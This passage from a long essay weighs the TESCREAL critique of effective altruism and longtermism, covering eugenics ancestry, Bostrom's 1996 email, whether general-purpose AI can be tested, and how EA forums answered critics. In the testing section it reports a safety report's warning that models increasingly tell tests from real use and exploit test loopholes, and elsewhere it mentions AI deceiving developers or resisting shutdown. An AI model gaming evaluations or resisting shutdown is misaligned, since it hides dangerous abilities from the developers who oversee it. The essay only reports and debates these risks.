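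But Brennan finds little sign that effective altruists have acted on the monstrous ideas. They speak of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, though few can explain why they stopped where they did. 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. Many of the activities that Torres holds against the movement are ordinary, such as raising money, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists. The obvious counterexample is Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that the movement condemned it and that every large movement contains people who do evil. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because Bankman-Fried was also one of the movement's biggest donors and had earned money in order to give it away.

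Brennan gives two different accounts of what divides the sides. The first is that they disagree about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, someone who doesn't will worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". By the end of the essay, however, Brennan describes the dispute as "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like".

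These can't both be complete, but they fit together better if the first concerns what to work on now and the second concerns where humanity should end up. Brennan is especially critical of the second. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation and economic growth, and Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today. A society that stopped trying to control nature would have no ventilators and no intensive care for premature babies. Brennan acknowledges that Torres may mean only that some technologies are too dangerous to develop. If so, this part of the disagreement is much smaller, because Bostrom has said something similar.

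Neither account allows for the moral disagreement between Torres and Balwit about creating people, which would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts.

### Does descent from eugenics matter?

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society, and Globaia's guide includes this among the paper's evidence that the movements descend from eugenics. The other six movements are less directly connected to Huxley. In a conversation for Truthdig, Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. That description fits extropianism well but effective altruism badly, since much of effective altruism's early inspiration came from Peter Singer's arguments about famine relief.

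According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), an account of the dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment, some on the ethics side have claimed that all concerns about alignment are fundamentally eugenic. That doesn't follow from the ancestry. Whether an AI system deceives its developers or resists being switched off doesn't depend on what Huxley believed, and engineers can investigate the question without settling the history.

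In her 2021 defence of longtermism, Balwit replies that medicine also has an abusive past, and that nobody thinks this discredits medicine today. The comparison helps transhumanists only up to a point, because doctors regained trust partly by changing the rules, above all by requiring patients' consent. Transhumanists can say they have made a similar change, since they want individuals, not the state, to decide about enhancement. That removes force, the worst feature of the first wave of eugenics.

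It does not remove the habit of ranking people by ability, the inheritance that matters most to Gebru and Torres. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, argues that the bundle relies on the first wave's idea of intelligence, so its promises to "all of humanity" leave Black people out. The linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", also says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the idea of measuring a person's cognitive ability with a single number comes from race science.

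But AI companies don't always need that notion. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't use IQ or rank any group of people above another, though one can object to it as a goal because it values people's abilities by what employers will pay for them.

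### Bostrom's email

The best-known evidence that the old attitudes persist is an email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was in his early twenties. He was defending blunt speech and gave as an example the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought was true. He used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the sentence.

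In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archives, and published the email himself with an apology. He repudiated the email completely and called the slur repulsive. He said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was not his area and that he would leave it to others.

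The Centre for Effective Altruism quickly condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Some members of the EA Forum accepted his apology, while others complained that he had retracted the wording but left the claim about race open. Oxford investigated, and according to Bostrom, it told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

The email supports Gebru and Torres in part, because it shows that a founder of the study of existential risk once held a racist belief and felt able to share it on a mailing list where several of these movements took shape. His apology gives them some further support, because it doesn't reject the belief, though one sentence would have been enough to do so. But they claim that such attitudes are "pervasive" in the community, and to show that they would need something like a survey, preferably one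 that compares the community with other academics and technology workers. Neither a collection of the worst things prominent members have said nor an official condemnation can establish how common the attitudes are.

### Can anyone test a general-purpose system?

This claim does not depend on the argument about eugenics, and it may be the paper's most useful. *Gender Shades*, Gebru's study with Buolamwini, shows why scope matters. The programs it tested had only one job, so the two researchers could define a mistake and count how often it occurred. A chatbot is harder to test this way because nobody can list every job people will give it.

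Bender adds that claims about a model's general "capabilities" extrapolate from a finite set of test questions. She argues that nobody has grounds for this extrapolation without a theory of how the system produces its answers.

Gebru and Torres called AGI "an imagined system", and its definition is still disputed, but general-purpose models can now do much that was once only imagined. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells for every kind of work. Bender's objection is weak here, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone arrived at it.

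The argument is much stronger when the claim is that a model is *safe*, because that claim covers everything the model will do later. Developers deal with this by testing for particular dangers. They can check whether a model will help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank without listing all its other uses, and such checks do find things. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

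A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, which could lead developers to miss dangerous abilities. Gebru and Torres worried that the list of uses was endless. This problem is worse, because even a well-chosen test may mislead.

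So the claim that general systems cannot be tested is right only in the sense that no existing set of tests can certify such a system as safe for whatever people do with it. Tests can still reveal something about the system. Some of the companies' leaders come close to agreeing. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's response to a proposed Californian safety law, which called the "nascency" of the science of AI evaluation a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Gebru and Torres treat the same immaturity as a reason not to build the systems, and they and Amodei disagree about who should bear the risk while the science matures.

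A narrowly defined task makes proper testing possible but does not guarantee it. The programs examined in *Gender Shades* had a very narrow task, yet companies were already selling them when two outside researchers exposed their errors.

### How the term has spread

Journalists took up the acronym before the paper came out. Torres noted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that, by June 2023, the *Financial Times* and *Business Insider* had used or investigated it, and Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his online profile. Older transhumanists were less sure it described them. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with the movement, asked Torres in the magazine Mindplex whether many people accepted the whole bundle, and said his attitude to those who took it too seriously had always been "are you for real?"

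The paper appeared in a special issue on ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power, which Torres and the editors discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In July 2025 the British left-wing magazine *Tribune* relied on Torres to explain what technology billionaires believe, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*. The Oxford encyclopedia entry has since brought the term into academic reference works, although one of the term's inventors wrote the entry.

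Some recent writers apply the idea more widely than the paper's caveat suggests. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, an article for the Reactionary Politics Research Network, examines TESCREAL as the ideology of "Tech Bros" and argues that warnings of a rogue AI hide reactionary aims. Her "Tech Bros" include chief executives and former employees who have spoken out against their old companies.

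## Whether the criticised communities engaged, dismissed or ignored the critics

Torres has accused the leaders of effective altruism of suppressing criticism, while some effective altruists think their movement has already spent far too much time on Torres. Both can cite real evidence, so this section first defines its terms. Engaging with an argument means answering it in public and conceding whatever is right in it. Dismissing it means rejecting it because of the critic's motives, tone or conduct. A community ignores an argument when neither the people whose work it attacks nor the leaders of the main organisations answer it. A single post can engage with one argument and dismiss another.

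### The first replies

Belfield's March 2021 post, *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, was engagement by this definition, since he granted much of the case against Bostrom. Some commenters conceded more than he had. The user who had put Torres's mini-book on a reading list answered that no donor can buy the kind of policy that Belfield expected to cut existential risk by 1–10%. By the user's estimate, spending $50 million might raise the chance of a strong arms-control regime by 1–5%, which makes the donor's expected effect between 0.01% and 0.5%. The user, a longtermist like Belfield, therefore defended Torres's description against his rebuttal, saying that trading small cuts in risk against present lives was "part of the deal". Another commenter, Dylan Balfour, thought that the scholarly sense of "white supremacism" might fit Beckstead's passage on rich countries, though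 not Beckstead himself.

Other readers thought Belfield should not have replied. A user called Halstead commented that Torres was pursuing personal vendettas and that people should have stopped engaging years earlier. The comment received 199 points, compared with 138 for Belfield's post. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Torres had once been a visitor, sympathised with Halstead. He wrote that Torres responded to disagreement by insinuating that white supremacists were closing ranks, and that this made discussion impossible.

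Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded a recurring point in Torres's work. The field began in elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and he agreed that people from such a narrow background should not plan the long-term future by themselves. He was less persuasive when he quoted a 2015 article in which Torres had used the growth of the world's Muslim population to warn of apocalyptic violence. He credited Torres with more nuanced views since then. The article may show a double standard, but it does not make Beckstead's reasoning any sounder.

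In May 2021 the forum's moderators banned Torres for a year for swearing at Ó hÉigeartaigh and repeatedly calling him a liar. The moderators said the ban had nothing to do with Torres's academic work, which other users were free to post and defend. They also warned Halstead for making accusations before substantiating them.

Because of the ban, Torres could not respond on the EA Forum when Balwit published her reply there that December. Torres instead posted the rejoinder on LessWrong in January 2022, where it had a score of −41 in August 2026, according to the links listed under *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*.

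In that rejoinder Torres engaged directly with Balwit, reproducing her text and answering it passage by passage. But Torres began by questioning her motives, arguing that Bostrom ran the institute that employed her and that she would lose any hope of funding if she agreed with his critics. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to check Balwit's quotations, but it doesn't answer them. A commenter under the LessWrong copy suggested that Torres might get more serious discussion by presenting only the strongest claims.

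### The debate over replying

Linch, a longtermist researcher, asked why Balwit had put so much work into her post, which takes about 43 minutes to read. Linch found Torres's essays "somewhat sloppily argued", guessed that most longtermist researchers agreed, and later added that it seemed unwise to spend so long on someone arguing in bad faith.

In reply, a former organiser of a local group said members had raised serious concerns after reading Torres. Another commenter expected to send Balwit's post to academic colleagues who had come across the essays. Balwit said people outside the movement had been asking her about the essays, and she had had nothing good to show them. Linch accepted this and admitted overestimating how obvious the essays' faults would be to other readers.

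Nearly all of these reasons concern people the essays might put off. Few commenters said Torres deserved an answer because Torres might be right, although David Mathers came close when he defended the objection about saving and creating lives.

The EA Forum was an odd place for the reply if it was meant for outsiders. One commenter urged Balwit to submit a version to *Aeon* or *Current Affairs*, where Torres's readers would see it and Wikipedia's editors could cite it. Another feared that this would send more readers to Torres's original piece, and preferred an article that made the case for longtermism without mentioning Torres. A third, also a longtermist, called that an attempt to hide criticism, and said that hiding it because the stakes were enormous followed the reasoning Torres had warned about. The second commenter's plan would not have hidden all criticism, since a fair article on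 longtermism would have included some, but it would have left Torres's particular arguments unanswered where they had appeared.

In *Effective altruism before the memes started* (2021), a writer called Devin recalls that the movement responded differently to an attack in 2013. Two people from Charity Navigator, an American charity evaluator, had published an article that Devin considers much worse than anything by Torres. MacAskill emailed them to find out exactly where they disagreed, then published a polite answer in the same publication. After the *Current Affairs* essay, as far as Devin could tell, MacAskill only left a couple of comments on the EA Forum that touched on related points without naming the essay.

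Commenters replied that a movement should not depend on its founders to answer every critic, and that Belfield had already written at length. One commenter, who was still on speaking terms with Torres, said that the several people Torres had attacked by name saw no use in answering, because Torres felt justified and was unlikely to be persuaded. Devin thought a reply would have been worthwhile anyway, because outsiders and doubtful members would have read it too, which seems right to me. Devin also said that nobody can answer every critic who deserves an answer, and that it is better to admit this than to become "trigger happy with accusations of bad faith".

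Some senior figures answered indirectly. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours promoted an interview as a response to the concerns, again without naming the essay. One commenter counted the discussion of fanaticism in Greaves and MacAskill's revised paper as a reply. In the comments on Balwit's post, someone writing as a founder of effective altruism corrected Torres on what the movement had nearly been called. Beckstead answered Torres's reading of his thesis in a Facebook comment. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky wrote any of the main replies, and in his 2023 apology Bostrom addressed his email but not Torres's philosophical objections.

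The debate resumed after the international AI safety summit of November 2023. An EA Forum user argued that the movement had done almost nothing about Torres, who had gained a large media presence and turned possible allies against it. Another replied that conflict attracts clicks, so ignoring an attack is usually wise. The first user's claim overlooks Belfield and Balwit, but it fairly describes what a reader of *Aeon* would have seen.

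### Where the replies appeared

None of the main replies appeared where the criticism was published. For example, *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's "Against longtermism"* appeared on the EA Forum, and Christopher King wrote *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* for LessWrong after the acronym TESCREAL began to spread on Twitter.

| Reply | What it answered | Where it appeared |
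|---|---|---|
| Belfield, March 2021 | Torres's mini-book | EA Forum |
| Balwit, December 2021 | The *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* essays | EA Forum |
| *Remarks about longtermism* | The *Aeon* essay | EA Forum |
| Hughes and Sennesh, June 2023 | The TESCREAL label | Medium |
| King | Criticism using the label | LessWrong |
| Brennan, 2024 | The TESCREAL label | *Asterisk* |

Medium is open to anyone, but the other sites belong to the movements or have ties to them. It is not clear whether anyone offered *Aeon* or *Current Affairs* a reply, so editors' decisions, as well as the writers' choices, may have affected where the replies appeared.

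The replies also deal with Torres far more than with Gebru, partly because Belfield and Balwit wrote before the two critics began working together. Brennan, who could have addressed both, says in a footnote that the essay will mostly discuss Torres, who has written far more about their views. That is reasonable for an essay about the TESCREAL bundle, but it leaves out what AI companies do to workers, users and the people in their data, which is the subject Gebru knows best.

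### Effective altruists and Gebru

Within months of the *Aeon* essay, Gebru quoted it in a Twitter thread against longtermism and AI safety. An EA Forum user asked someone to write a "kind, thoughtful response" and warned that personal attacks on a respected researcher would make the movement look bad. One effective altruist replied on Twitter, agreed that people should also work on the harms technology does now, and described the movement's members as caring.

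One commenter on the forum thought this conceded too much to someone who would never be satisfied. The commenter wrote that there were strong arguments that people overstate the present harms of technology, and that work on those harms was unlikely to do as much good as work on poverty, factory farming or existential risk. The commenter wanted "a polite but firm defense" of the movement's views. The comment at least addresses the substance of the critique, but it doesn't include the strong arguments it mentions.

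Another user asked how effective altruists could work with researchers like Gebru, who seemed like natural allies. Both groups worry about a few companies controlling a powerful technology, and the user thought Google's dismissal of Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell showed why this was a concern. One reply doubted that productive disagreement with Gebru was possible and suggested writing for onlookers instead.

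In the later debate over whether to ignore Torres, a commenter said that the time to build this alliance had been when Google forced Gebru out. The commenter had found no prominent effective altruists on a list of her supporters. The commenter thought better rebuttals of Torres would not have fixed the rift, because researchers on present harms believed that people worried about extinction were ignoring their concerns and making the harms worse.

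In a LessWrong post, King proposed "understanding and kindness". He argued that the two camps want much the same things and differ mainly over how likely a singularity is. He included emails he had written to Gebru and Bender, praising their research and regretting that people in his community had treated them harshly. He invited readers to send similar emails.

The emails are courteous, but they do not address the critics' arguments. King says that the critics were not interested in arguments about whether AI threatens human survival, and he does not take up their arguments about money, institutions and power. Many of the critics had also said they feared for their physical safety, as King notes, so a wave of messages from strangers in response to his invitation might not have reassured them.

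### The arguments nobody took up

None of the replies in the table answers Gebru and Torres's points about labour, resources and accountability. Most of them came out before the *First Monday* paper, but Gebru had been making similar points for years. An answer would have to address, for example, whether AI companies can train their models without exploiting workers, who should bear the environmental cost, and who is responsible when a chatbot deceives someone.

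The closest thing to an answer is the argument about priorities. One forum user wrote that before effective altruists spend money on the present harms of AI, somebody must show that it would do more good there than elsewhere, for instance on global health. This is a sensible test for a donor choosing between charities, but it works less well against Gebru and Torres, who say that the movement helped to cause the harms. People accused of causing harm can't answer the accusation by showing that their money would do more good elsewhere.

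Effective altruists can reply that they do not own the AI companies. Most of them have never worked for one, and many want the companies to slow down. But some helped to fund or staff those companies, and another commenter in the same discussion wrote that someone worried about extinction had started OpenAI, setting off a race that brought scams and data theft. Effective altruists could have discussed with Gebru how much responsibility the wider movement bears for this without settling any question about eugenics or the far future.

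Torres has answered several rebuttals in the rejoinder to Balwit and the FAQ on TESCREAL. Gebru has not made a comparable reply in these exchanges, but few of the rebuttals were addressed to her.

Posts sharing Torres's later work often got low scores on the EA Forum, but this did not always end the discussion. One user shared Torres's critique of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and complained that readers were "downvoting into oblivion" something worth discussing. The critique included a thought experiment about two worlds. In World A, 20 billion people live at the same time, use everything up and die out. In World B, a million people live in each generation, but humanity lasts 300,000 years and reaches a total of 10 billion. Torres expected longtermists to prefer World A because it contains more happy people.

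A longtermist replied at length, calling the passage cynical because it attributed an answer to longtermists. He guessed that effective altruists would split about evenly. But he was also drawn to World B, whose people could plan for the future and see themselves as part of a continuing civilisation. The user who had shared the critique said they had hoped for this kind of conversation.

### Accusations about conduct

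A pseudonymous author published a dossier on Torres in 2022, and another user reposted it on the EA Forum on 1 May 2024. The repost had 255 points in August 2026. The author alleges that Torres misrepresented several philosophers, harassed people who had asked to be left alone, and used a second account to evade the forum's ban. Torres has called the dossier false and defamatory and has accused its author of stalking and threats. The author denies the stalking and threats, and later added that an Oxford doctoral student outside the movement had checked the dossier and found it substantially true.

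Of these allegations, only misrepresentation is relevant to the arguments, and anyone can check it against the texts. Torres unfairly cut some quotations from Bostrom, but the objection to creating people in order to increase total wellbeing does not depend on those cuts.

Torres also reports death threats and intimidation, and blames people in the movement. Brennan condemns the threats without reservation but denies that they represent effective altruism, arguing that if even one person in ten thousand thinks threats are acceptable, any well-known critic will receive some. This argument explains how threats could come from a movement whose leaders oppose them, but it does not establish who sent the ones Torres reports.

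### "Democratising Risk"

Two other critics, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published "Democratising Risk" in December 2021, the same month as Balwit's reply. Like Torres, they criticised a "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk, which they thought built contested values into what looked like neutral analysis. Torres had worked on a very early draft and later claimed to have been forced off the project. Cremer said she and Kemp had made the decision themselves, with Torres's agreement. Torres apologised for any mistake of memory.

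The paper's public reception was far warmer than any Torres received. Cremer's post about it had 268 points and 311 comments in May 2026, according to the EA Forum's index *Criticism of effective altruism culture*. MacAskill thanked Cremer and her co-author and offered to help fund more criticism of this kind. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that anyone who had warned of angry funders did not speak for the organisation. Others objected that the paper covered too much at once and misread Bostrom on surveillance.

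Cremer wrote that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said some reviewers, often senior scholars, had privately tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. The funders' assurances suggest that it was exaggerated, but young researchers who share it will still keep quiet.

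The EA Forum post *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* treats the episode as typical. It argues that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism but resist deep criticism, that few deep critiques get funding, and that grantmakers have similar backgrounds and opinions.

Thorstad (2026), although a critic himself, disagrees and argues in *Getting it right (Part 4)* that effective altruists often engage with critics remarkably well. The EA Forum ran a $120,000 contest for criticism in 2022, and Open Philanthropy ran a $225,000 contest in 2023 for challenges to its views on AI. At least 115 posts on the forum have discussed Thorstad's work. When he applied for a grant for his blog, the funding platform Manifund gave him twice what he had asked for within a day.

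Thorstad's experience counts against the claim in Torres's rejoinder that critics of longtermism "will never get an EA grant". It is weaker evidence about critics who reject the movement's methods altogether, because he mostly argues in the movement's own terms, by disputing estimates and probabilities. He acknowledges that many critics feel badly treated. He names Torres, Cremer and Kemp among the people whose criticism effective altruists have discussed extensively. He does not name Gebru, but he offers the list only as a sample.
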